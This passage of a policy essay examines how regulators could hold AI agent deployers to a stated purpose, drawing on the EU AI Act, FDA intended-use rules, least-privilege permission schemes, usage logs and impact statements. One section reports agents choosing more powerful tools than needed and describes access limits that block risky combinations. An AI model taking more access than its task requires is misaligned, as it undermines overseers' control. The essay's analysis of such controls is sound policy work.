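Data protection law might lead to a similar comparison indirectly. In the UK and the EU, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment if its plans are likely to pose a high risk to people. The assessment must cover whether using personal data is necessary and proportionate to the purpose. If the dental practice's plans carried such a risk, and a booking assistant could do the same job with far less patient data, the practice would struggle to show that its agent needed the extra data.

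This argument would not apply to an agent that handles no personal data, such as one that orders stock for a warehouse, however expensive its mistakes. It also favours the option that uses less data, which is not always the narrower system. A small model and a leading model that read the same forty emails use the same patient data. A booking assistant and a general agent also use the same data if the practice connects the agent only to the inbox and the diary.

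The practice could therefore state a specific purpose, limit the agent to the patient data it needs, and satisfy the data rules without recording why a narrower tool would not have been enough.

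## What holds a deployer to the purpose it stated?

Suppose a rule requires the benefits office to compare its general agent with narrower options. The office then gains by listing many tasks in its stated purpose, because each added task is one that the mail sorter or the form reader might not handle. If a second rule puts strict duties on any AI that helps decide who gets a benefit, the office gains by listing few tasks and describing the same agent as a mail sorter. The office can file both descriptions unless someone compares them with each other or with what the agent does.

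Neither document has to contain a lie, since the office does get unusual requests and most of the agent's work may well be mail. But if a stated purpose isn't enforced in practice, it will tend to be wrong in whichever direction helps the person writing it.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest duties, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the definition quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation are the evidence for that purpose. The provider is usually the developer, so the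 intended purpose and the deployer's stated purpose normally come from different parties.

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. The list includes AI that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for benefits. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the draft, a system stays on the list even if a caseworker makes the final decision, because its purpose is the same.

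Providers can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The act's recitals list sorting incoming documents into categories and turning unstructured data into structured data as examples of narrow procedural tasks. These come close to describing the benefits office's mail sorter and form reader.

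The exemption therefore gives the office a reason to buy narrow tools, and gives the seller of a general agent a reason to describe it as a narrow tool. The provider makes the assessment itself, although a national authority can later overrule it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that much therefore depends on how well the provider documents its reasoning.

Another chapter of the Commission's draft would stop providers from dividing a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. If several linked AI systems together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would classify them as one system, and it would treat coordinating agents the same way. A narrow tool like the office's form reader might therefore lose its exemption if it passed its results to another tool that recommended decisions.

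### Systems sold for any purpose

General-purpose systems are harder to classify because their providers don't name a use. Under the Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system as high-risk. This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promoted it.

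OpenAI's description of Dots as able to do "nearly anything" is an example of this kind of broad presentation, though the classification of Dots would depend on the rest of OpenAI's materials. Under the draft, a provider that wants to sell a general agent without taking on the high-risk duties has to state in all its materials which uses the agent is not intended for.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were postponed partly because technical standards were late, and by October only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared. Until December 2027, the benefits office has no high-risk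 duties to avoid, so it has little reason to understate what its agent does.

### When the purpose changes

If someone gives a high-risk system a purpose not covered by its first assessment, the system needs a new assessment. If a deployer changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. Schnurr's example is a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on top of it to rank job applicants.

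In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Human resources staff still rank candidates by hand, but they start asking the assistant to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates' skills. Nobody has decided to change the assistant's purpose, and it is unclear whether it has changed. An agent could also do part of a high-risk task on its own initiative while pursuing a wider goal. Schnurr thinks the rule is poorly suited to such cases, because general-purpose systems usually have no assessed purpose to compare the new use with.

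Providers of high-risk systems also choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment covers more later changes, so the provider is less likely to need another. But the provider has to show at the start that the system is acceptable across that whole range. In an alternatives analysis, by contrast, a deployer can add a task to the purpose without taking on any extra burden.

Purposes can also drift through many changes that are each too small to trigger a review. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office could consider periodically checking whether such changes have added up to a substantial one, though he would weigh this against the extra work for companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series that included his paper. His general preference for leaving routine updates alone would suit these companies, but the periodic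 check would not.

### Inferring purpose from the product

US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) look beyond a medical device's label to determine its intended use. 21 CFR 801.4, reproduced in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer this intent from what they say, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution. According to Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), the FDA asserts broad authority to find that a product has a medical purpose even when the company makes no medical claims.

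An AI regulator could apply the same test to the dental practice. If the practice stated that its agent handles appointments, but had connected the agent to the payment account and given the bookkeeper a login, the regulator could infer that the agent's purpose included payments.

Courts have been more cautious than the FDA. With few exceptions, they have judged intended use by a manufacturer's promotional claims, according to an article in The National Law Review. In the best-known dispute, the FDA tried in 1996 to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. The manufacturers made no medical claims, so the FDA relied on evidence that they knew what nicotine did to the body and designed cigarettes to supply it.

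The Fourth Circuit ruled against the FDA in 1998, mainly because it thought Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco. It also remarked that no court had ever found an intended use without claims by the manufacturer. The Supreme Court agreed in 2000 that the FDA lacked this authority, but did not decide whether a product can have an intended use that nobody has claimed for it.

Doctors may use a device in ways its maker never promoted, and the maker may know this. The FDA spent six years revising its rule on how such uses affect a product's intended use. Drug and biotechnology companies objected to clauses that let the FDA regulate products by their actual use, and the agency delayed a 2017 version indefinitely, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes long-awaited intended use rule*. Under the 2021 text, a company's knowledge of such uses can count as evidence of a new intended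 use, but the FDA cannot infer one solely from the company's knowledge that health care providers prescribe or use the device that way.

The provider of a general agent is in a similar position, since it knows that some customers will use the agent for almost anything. The Commission's draft is stricter than the FDA's rule here, because a foreseeable use can count against a provider that fails to exclude it. Deployers have less excuse than providers or device makers. When the benefits office's agent is used in unexpected ways, the users are the office's own staff, so the office can find out and stop them.

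### Permissions that match the stated tasks

A deployer can also build its stated purpose into the agent's permissions, so that the agent can reach only what the listed tasks require. Most systems allow far more access than this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one software project. The task needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every project its user can reach.

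In one study, 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had more access than they needed. In another, six of eleven agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Asking the user to approve each request is a weak safeguard, since one company reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests.

Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with a small baseline of access and borrow more for limited periods, up to a maximum set by its owner. The system would refuse some combinations altogether. In their main example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. Borrowing access gets more expensive as the agent approaches such a combination, because the system multiplies the price by:

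s = 1 / (1 − share of the forbidden combination held)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two. It would be infinite with all three, so an agent that has two cannot get the third. The session also records what the agent has read, because an agent that has lost access to a file may still remember its contents.

In the benefits office, letters from the public are untrusted input, claimants' files are sensitive data, and sending a reply passes information out. A general agent that read the letters, used the files and sent the replies in one session would break the rule, so a caseworker or a separate system would have to send them.

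A regulator could require an agent's maximum access to match its stated tasks. Under the proposal, if the agent repeatedly needs more access for legitimate work, its owner may approve a larger baseline. In a regulated deployment, the regulator could also have to approve any change that went beyond the stated purpose. Nobody has tested the scheme, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well it would work.

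Permissions also control actions and accounts rather than tasks. An agent that can write in a claimant's file can save either a draft reply or a recommendation to refuse the claim, and an access system may not be able to distinguish the two.

### Comparing the log with the declaration

Usage logs can show what an agent did with its access. In this invented example, the benefits office declared five tasks and its agent did 10,000 jobs in the next six months:

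| Task | Declared? | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Sort mail | Yes | 6,200 |
| Extract form fields | Yes | 2,900 |
| Draft replies | Yes | 850 |
| Book appointments | Yes | 0 |
| Unusual requests | Yes | 12 |
| Recommend whether to approve a claim | No | 38 |

The office excluded narrower options because it said it needed a system that could book appointments and handle unusual requests. But its agent has booked no appointments and handled only 12 unusual requests. A regulator could ask the office to repeat the comparison without those two tasks. Based on the earlier test scores, the form reader and the smaller model would between them pass all three remaining declared tasks, at least when screened separately.

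The 38 recommendations are only 0.4% of the jobs, but they are the jobs most likely to make the system high-risk under the AI Act. A regulator who looked only for large discrepancies would miss them.

The office may have a good explanation for the unused tasks. Perhaps the diary software was not ready, or the agent is a backup for a busy season that has not started. It would help to agree at the start how long a task can go unused before the office has to drop it from its stated purpose.

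Someone also has to label the jobs. An office that labelled its own could file the recommendations under "draft replies", so the regulator would need to read a sample. Even an accurate log covers only what the agent produced. In Schnurr's human resources example, the log would contain the CV summaries but not how much they influenced the ranking. Detailed logs would also hold claimants' personal data, which the office would have to protect.

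### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The state relaxed some of its rules to allow this. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla limits this relief to AI services "solely as outlined in the Proposal" that the company submitted. Any change to the proposal needs written approval signed by all the parties.

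All other laws still apply, which gives Nolla a strong reason to keep to its purpose. If its AI started prescribing for another condition, the agreement would not protect the company for that work. The state would only have to show that the service was not in the proposal, not that Nolla had misstated its purpose.

Human oversight of Utah's AI pilot for initial prescriptions loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

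A hundred patients is a small test. If each patient gets one prescription, errors are independent, and the physician finds no serious ones, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures also assume that the physician notices every error.

The narrow purpose makes these numbers more informative. All of the first 100 patients want treatment for acne, and the AI chooses from a short list, so each case is evidence about the next. A general medical agent's first 100 patients might have 60 different complaints, and the state would learn very little about any of them.

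The consumer group Public Citizen objected to this kind of staging months before the acne pilot began. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned that some pilots create a path for human review to become "episodic rather than continuous", which fairly describes reviewing a weekly sample. The risk seems easier to accept for acne cream than for most medicines, which is another reason not to let the purpose expand without a new review.

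Utah had previously approved a separate pilot for Doctronic. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also describes a system with a specific job, handling routine prescription renewals. The companies themselves proposed what their systems would do, so neither agreement shows how to keep a purpose narrow when the company would prefer a broad one. Utah could also offer the companies relief from rules. A dental practice that subscribes to a general agent does not need such relief, so a regulator would need some other way to hold it to its stated purpose, such as a duty to register.

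### One declaration for two rules

A regulator could make the deployer declare its tasks once, and use that list to determine which alternatives qualify, which duties apply and what the agent can access. The two incentives would then work against each other. If the benefits office added "recommend decisions on claims", it would exclude the form reader but take on the duties for high-risk systems. If it left the task out, it would avoid those duties, but the agent would not be allowed to do that work and narrower tools would be more likely to qualify.

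This would not deter every kind of padding, because a deployer still benefits from adding a task whenever it gains more from excluding a rival than it loses in extra duties. Recommending decisions on claims brings burdensome duties, but the office could instead add "write birthday messages for staff", which brings almost none and excludes the form reader just as effectively.

Each listed task would therefore need to place some added burden on the deployer. The regulator could require the office to test the agent on real examples of each task, and could disregard any tasks that, according to the log, nobody used. It would still have to check separately for demands for a single system and for unnecessarily high thresholds, since a deployer can add these without lengthening the list.

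A single declaration could also encourage honest deployers to overstate their purposes. If adding a task later took six months, the office would start by listing everything it might want. Quick approval for low-risk additions would reduce this temptation, provided someone occasionally reviewed the additions together.

In the EU, a single declaration would also have to combine two parties' accounts, because the AI Act relies mainly on the provider's account of the system and an alternatives analysis would rely on the deployer's. It might be simpler to keep separate documents and let regulators use each as evidence about the other. The FDA can already treat a company's written statements as evidence of intended use, regardless of the label. Under a similar rule for AI, if the benefits office had told one regulator that its agent must handle any request, it would struggle to persuade another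 that the agent only sorted the mail.

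## How could a regulator police the definition of the task?

A binding declaration stops the benefits office from using its agent for work it didn't list, but the office could still write a list that only a general agent can satisfy, so someone has to check the list first. Proposals by legal scholars and policy groups, who have been adapting environmental impact statements to software since at least 2017, are a starting point for this check.

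### Impact statements for algorithms

In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, Selbst (2017) proposed that US police departments write an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting software that predicts crime. He took most of its contents from the NEPA regulations then in force. A department would explore all reasonable alternatives, describe each in enough detail for outsiders to compare them, include the option of not using the software, name its preferred option in a draft, and look for ways to reduce the harm.

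Selbst mainly had other algorithms in mind as alternatives. A department could predict something different, collect better data or give the software different facts to work with. It would explain these choices, measure how well each version worked and compare their effects on different racial groups. The number of possible algorithms is practically infinite, so Selbst relied heavily on the word "reasonable" and expected lawsuits over its meaning.

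A department that stated its purpose as "predict burglaries" would compare one predictor with another, and better street lighting would not count as an alternative. The department would still have to consider doing nothing, but Selbst expected departments to give that option too little attention, because police tend to look for reasons to adopt new technology.

Selbst's proposal does give the public an early chance to challenge the purpose. People would comment twice, first before the department drafted its statement and then on the draft. Selbst thought the early comments could expose choices that engineers had made without noticing, such as which definition of fairness to use. A resident could also ask why the department wanted to predict burglaries when it could try to prevent them.

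In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a report from the AI Now Institute, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to public agencies in general. An agency would publish a system's purpose and reach before acquiring it, assess the likely harms, plan how outside researchers could examine it, and take public comments. These duties would apply however the agency got the system. The data analysis company Palantir had given its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Similarly, a benefits office might get a general agent without buying one if its software supplier added it to the existing package. A rule for AI should therefore apply when an organisation starts using a system, whether or not it paid.

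A more recent proposal, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, would apply to private companies. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the bill in June 2025, and it covers automated systems that help make important decisions about people. A company would have to describe the process it was replacing, the known faults of that process, the need for the new system and its intended purpose. It would also have to record which alternatives to its data it had explored.

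The bill comes closest to requiring companies to consider alternatives when it deals with harms they leave in place. A company would have to name a compelling interest and explain why it "cannot be satisfied by other means". A narrower system could be one of those means, but the company could still describe the interest in a way that suited the system it wanted. LegiScan (2025), a bill tracker, listed the bill as pending in a Senate committee. If it passed, the Federal Trade Commission would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that.

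General-purpose systems are hard to assess on forms like these. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, asked 38 students to role-play product teams and fill in one of three existing forms, from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, Canada's Treasury Board or Microsoft. Half the teams assessed an imaginary general-purpose video chatbot, and the others assessed one with the same abilities that interviewed job applicants. Students with the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of all three forms did not seem to fit it. One wrote that the problems would depend on which industry used it.

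Johnson and Heidari concluded that existing forms work properly only when the use is well defined. The study was small, and the students had only a paragraph about each product, but a professional reviewer would probably have the same trouble with "any request".

The questions on a form also affected what students noticed. All five students who named stereotyping as a top concern afterwards had used the Microsoft form, which asks about it. A form that asked about narrower AI tools might likewise prompt deployers to consider them. One student who used the Canadian form wanted it to show which other choices would have lowered the risk score. That would have been a simple analysis of alternatives.

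### Who should write the purpose?

A regulator could let the deployer write the purpose and have a reviewer test whether it is reasonable. The regulator could instead write the purpose itself after hearing from the deployer, or use standard task definitions from a sector body, such as an association of benefits offices.

| | Deployer writes, reviewer tests | Regulator writes | Sector body publishes definitions |
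|---|---|---|---|
| **Closest precedent** | Courts in NEPA cases | The Army Corps under section 404 | Srinivasan and Laird's list of common uses |
| **Expertise needed** | Enough to recognise a weak reason | Knowledge of the office's work and of the products on sale | Knowledge of how most offices do the task |
| **Likely error** | Missing a requirement that nobody wrote down | Leaving out something the office needs | Fitting the average office but few real ones |
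| **How to game it** | Find a plausible reason for every requirement | Tell the regulator only what favours the agent | Write the definition around one supplier's product |

Testing a purpose that someone else has stated takes the least expertise. GAO could ask whether an aircraft mechanic could also work in the kitchen without knowing how to run an army base. But a reviewer who only reads documents may miss an unwritten assumption, such as the one in *Simmons* that the water had to come from a single source.

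Interviews could help a regulator check how an organisation has defined the task. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outside reviewers interview everyone involved with a system, from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and examine its data and test results. A mailroom clerk might mention that letters already go to three separate teams, which would weaken the office's case for a single system. The researchers tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. The results were encouraging, but the researchers ran both trials themselves.

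Outside reviewers may not stay independent. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst warned that professional assessors would probably depend on income from the companies they assess, and would get more business if they were known to be friendly. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the reviewers itself and paying them from a fee charged to all deployers.

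If the regulator writes the purpose, an official with no stake in the product has the final word, but the official still has to use that power. As the Seventh Circuit pointed out, the Corps's rules already required independent judgment at the time of *Simmons*, but the Corps adopted Marion's assumption anyway. An AI regulator with hundreds of applications to review could easily adopt applicants' assumptions too.

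Standard definitions would prevent repeated arguments about the same tasks. Srinivasan and Laird's list of common government uses of AI is a small-scale example. Each entry gives a goal, a specific use, and possible solutions with and without AI. For instance, to give the public accurate information faster, an agency could use a chatbot that writes answers, software that finds outdated web pages, a menu-based chatbot, or a better page of frequently asked questions. The list covers four goals and sets no thresholds, so a sector body would have a lot to add.

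A bad standard would also do more damage than a bad purpose written by a single office. If the largest supplier sold an agent that handled both mail and bookings, it might persuade the sector body to define the two jobs as one task. That would exclude mail sorters from every benefits office at once.

The three approaches would probably work best together. The sector body could define routine tasks, and a deployer that used those definitions unchanged would not have to justify them. A reviewer would check anything the deployer added. The regulator would write the purpose itself only when the risks were high or the deployer and reviewer could not agree.

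### A procedure for checking the task

The following procedure is an inference from highway planning, wetland permits and contract disputes. No regulator uses it for AI, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. State the problem without naming a solution.
2. List the tasks and how much work each involves.
3. Give evidence for each requirement.
4. Record every requirement that each option fails.
5. Strike out unsupported requirements and restore the options that only they removed.
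6. Test combinations of the remaining options from start to finish.

Suppose the benefits office says it needs "one system able to handle any request, with at least 94% of draft replies acceptable, in use by Monday". With the scores from the original example, only the general agent qualifies.

The office first restates the problem: claimants wait nine days for a reply, and it wants to cut this to three. Booking appointments has little to do with how long people wait for a letter, so the office has to explain separately what is wrong with the way it books them now. AASHTO similarly tells highway agencies to give the fundamental reasons for a project and leave out other benefits it might bring.

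Next, the office lists its tasks. Staff spend 500 hours a week on them: 200 sorting mail, 150 extracting fields from forms, 100 drafting replies, 30 booking appointments and 20 on unusual requests. A reviewer can see that "any request" matters mainly for the unusual requests, which staff could keep handling themselves.

The third step is to find evidence. AASHTO advises project teams to ask, for each need, whether they have data to support it, and to start from the data they need to explain the problem rather than the data they happen to have. The benefits office already had the agent's score of 94%, but it needed to know how good its caseworkers' letters are now. If about 90% are acceptable, a sample of 100 letters would measure this only to within about six percentage points, which is too imprecise to tell 90% from 94%. With 400 letters, the margin would be about three points.

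In this invented case, the reviewer reaches these findings:

| Requirement | The office's reason | The reviewer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Each option does all five tasks | Requests vary | Unsupported, because staff can do whatever a tool cannot |
| One system | The office needs a full record of changes to each file | Unsupported, because separate tools can write to one record; the office may require the record itself |
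| 94% of drafts acceptable | The agent scores 94% | Unsupported, because 90% of caseworkers' letters are acceptable; the threshold becomes 90% |
| In use by Monday | None | Unsupported, but a new benefit opens in three months, so that becomes the deadline |
| 97% of form fields correct | Errors delay payments | Supported by last year's payment records |

The fourth step shows which requirement removed which option. An accuracy requirement applies only to options that attempt the task.

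| Option | All five tasks | One system | 94% of drafts | By Monday | 97% of form fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Mail sorter | **Fails** | Passes | – | Passes | – |
| Form reader | **Fails** | Passes | – | Passes | Passes |
| Booking tool | **Fails** | Passes | – | Passes | – |
| Smaller model in a fixed workflow | **Fails** | Passes | **Fails** | **Fails** | **Fails** |
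| Combination | Passes | **Fails** | **Fails** | **Fails** | Passes |

Let K(a) be the set of requirements that option a fails, and U the set of unsupported requirements. The office must restore option a if:

K(a) ⊆ U

This means every requirement the option fails is unsupported. The option must also meet any requirements the reviewer has put in their place.

The mail sorter, form reader and booking tool count as alternatives again for the tasks they can do. The combination also counts again, because its drafts pass the new 90% threshold and it would take two months to build, which leaves a month to spare. The smaller model counts again for sorting mail and drafting replies, but the 97% requirement still rules it out for reading forms, because good evidence supports that requirement.

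The record has to show every requirement that each option fails. AASHTO recommends that highway agencies document their screening criteria, their data and their reasons for dropping each option, but a team could follow this advice and give only one reason per option. If the benefits office wrote only that the combination was "not one system", and the reviewer struck out that requirement, the office could reply that the drafts were not good enough. If it lost that argument too, it could say that the combination would not be ready by Monday. A complete table lets the reviewer deal with all three objections at once.

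It also shows which requirements need no evidence. If the office wants a system that works in Welsh and every option does, the reviewer can ignore that requirement because it rules out none of them.

The last step is to test combinations of tools, because their errors can build up. In the original example, the combination narrowly misses a target of acceptable replies to 90% of incoming letters, but it would pass if the sorter were right 99% of the time. The office might reach 99% by having a clerk check the letters the sorter marks as doubtful, if that halved the sorter's errors.

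The office could also keep the mail sorter and use the agent's underlying model only to draft replies, without giving it access to the payment account. If the drafts were as good as the agent's, this would succeed with about 92% of letters (0.98 × 0.94). AASHTO encourages teams to look for middle options like these, which give much of the benefit at lower cost or with less harm.

The office started with one option. It now has a general agent and two combinations that could do the whole job, and several tools that could do part of it. It still has to find out which is safest, and that may be the general agent.

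### When the deployer knows more than the reviewer

A reviewer will usually know less than the deployer about how the work gets done. Selbst argued in 2021 that impact assessments depend on expertise and information that only a system's creators have, so companies will inevitably have some discretion over what they report. Deployers may know less about the model than its developer does, but they know far more than a regulator about their own offices. The benefits office could say that its caseworkers can't work with two programs open at once, which a reviewer might find hard to check.

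Requiring evidence helps, because the reviewer only has to decide whether the office has supported its claim. If it hasn't, the reviewer removes the requirement from the task definition. This can exclude real needs that are hard to document. A caseworker with twenty years' experience may be right that letters get lost between systems, even without having counted the losses. The reviewer could keep that requirement while the office runs a short trial.

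Public comments can also supply missing knowledge. AASHTO notes that highway agencies commonly ask for comments on a draft purpose and then on a draft screening report. If the benefits office published its table of failures, the makers of the excluded tools would have a strong reason to correct any errors, as losing contractors do when they protest to GAO. Some would exaggerate what their products can do, so the reviewer would have to test their claims on the office's own letters.

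A supplier might refuse such a test because its software is a trade secret. Selbst answered a similar objection about police software by pointing out that testers can run cases through a system and study its outputs without seeing how it works.

He also thought the records would be useful for future policy even if companies did not comply fully. For example, if forty benefits offices dropped the same form reader because it could not read handwriting, the sector body would know to ask whether handwriting belonged in its standard definition.

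### Delay and changing products

In *Simmons*, the Corps never examined the need for a shared supply in the eight years after Marion applied for its permit, though it wrote a short assessment and a full impact statement and received over a thousand written comments. An AI regulator could avoid this by checking the purpose before the deployer studied anything else. To limit delay, it could give the reviewer, say, twenty working days for the first three steps. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the office could start on the tasks that nobody disputed, with access only to the files those tasks required.

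The reviewer's power to delay a project also needs a limit. AASHTO warns that if several agencies have to agree at every stage, any disagreement can stop a project. It suggests consulting them about the purpose and the range of options but requiring their agreement only on the preferred option. An AI regulator might do better to settle the purpose first, because a deployer that has already tested and connected an agent will find it much harder to start again.

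Products may change faster than a regulator can review them. Selbst saw a similar problem with police software, where an assessment written before a system is used can become wrong when the algorithm or the neighbourhood changes. One solution he mentioned was to monitor the results and update the plan when necessary.

The table of failures makes updating easier. A new product adds only one row. If the smaller model's maker released a version that read 98% of form fields correctly, the office would change a single entry, and the model would become an option for reading forms. Changing a requirement affects only one column, although the office would have to check every option against it.

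The office needs to know when to reconsider the alternatives it rejected. AASHTO tells highway agencies to revisit their screening if the remaining options become more expensive or less useful, or if new information undermines an earlier assumption. It also warns that restoring one option may mean reconsidering others. For AI, the renewal of a supplier's contract would be a convenient time for this review, because the office could switch without paying to leave early. Srinivasan and Laird add that agencies should not keep an AI system just because they have already spent money on it.

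### A regulator with an answer in mind

Regulators can also write a purpose to get the answer they want. An official who distrusted agents could define each task separately and ignore the errors that build up between tools, so that narrow tools always looked good enough. An official under pressure to promote AI could add "modernise public services" to every purpose.

The regulator should therefore have to give evidence for its own requirements and for removing any of the deployer's. It could also set the thresholds before seeing the products' scores. In the benefits office, a reviewer who did not know that the agent scored 94% and the smaller model 91% could not deliberately set a threshold between them to favour the agent. Suppliers advertise their scores, so the regulator won't always be able to avoid seeing them, but scores on the office's own letters would not exist until someone ran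 the test.

Under federal guidance, agencies other than the highway agencies should question a transport project's purpose only on matters important to their own legal responsibilities. An AI regulator responsible for safety could likewise question only the requirements that remove a possibly safer option. For example, it would have no reason to object if the office wanted a system that matched its existing screens, as long as the narrower tools could match them too.

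Deployers would also need a way to appeal. If federal agencies disagree about a highway project, its sponsor or the state's governor can call for a meeting, and the dispute can go as far as the President. A dispute over a mail sorter would need a quicker process, such as review by a second official who had not worked on the case. Selbst wanted courts to review the choices police made as well as their procedures, but he warned that strong review would shift those choices from police and the public to judges.

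### Deployments too small for a full review

The full procedure would be too burdensome for many organisations. Selbst faced the same objection about police, since the most common kind of US police department is a small-town force with ten or fewer officers. He replied that some cost is useful because it makes a department ask whether it really needs the software, and that states could share the work with local forces. He also suggested borrowing NEPA's exclusions and shorter assessments for minor cases.

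The size of the organisation is a poor guide to which AI deployments are minor. A six-person dental practice could do a lot of damage with a general agent connected to its payment account, while a bank with 50,000 staff could do very little with a tool that suggests meeting titles. A better rule would exempt a deployment if the system could reach only what its task required, could not spend money or change records, and sent nothing outside the organisation without a person's approval.

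The dental practice's fixed workflow would probably qualify if it only checked the diary and the receptionist pressed send on each email. A general agent with access to the inbox, diary and payment account would not, but the practice could complete a short version of the procedure for it, using the sector body's definition of booking appointments and giving evidence only for what the practice added.

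This exemption would also encourage deployers to choose narrower systems. A practice manager, for example, could avoid the paperwork by choosing the fixed workflow. Selbst made a similar argument about police, who might design a less discriminatory system from the start if it saved them from writing a full statement.

Some deployers would try to qualify by dividing a large deployment into small ones. The regulator could prevent this by counting systems as one deployment when they shared accounts or passed work to each other. If ten small agents each prepared part of a payment and an eleventh sent the money, the company would have to put all eleven through the procedure together.
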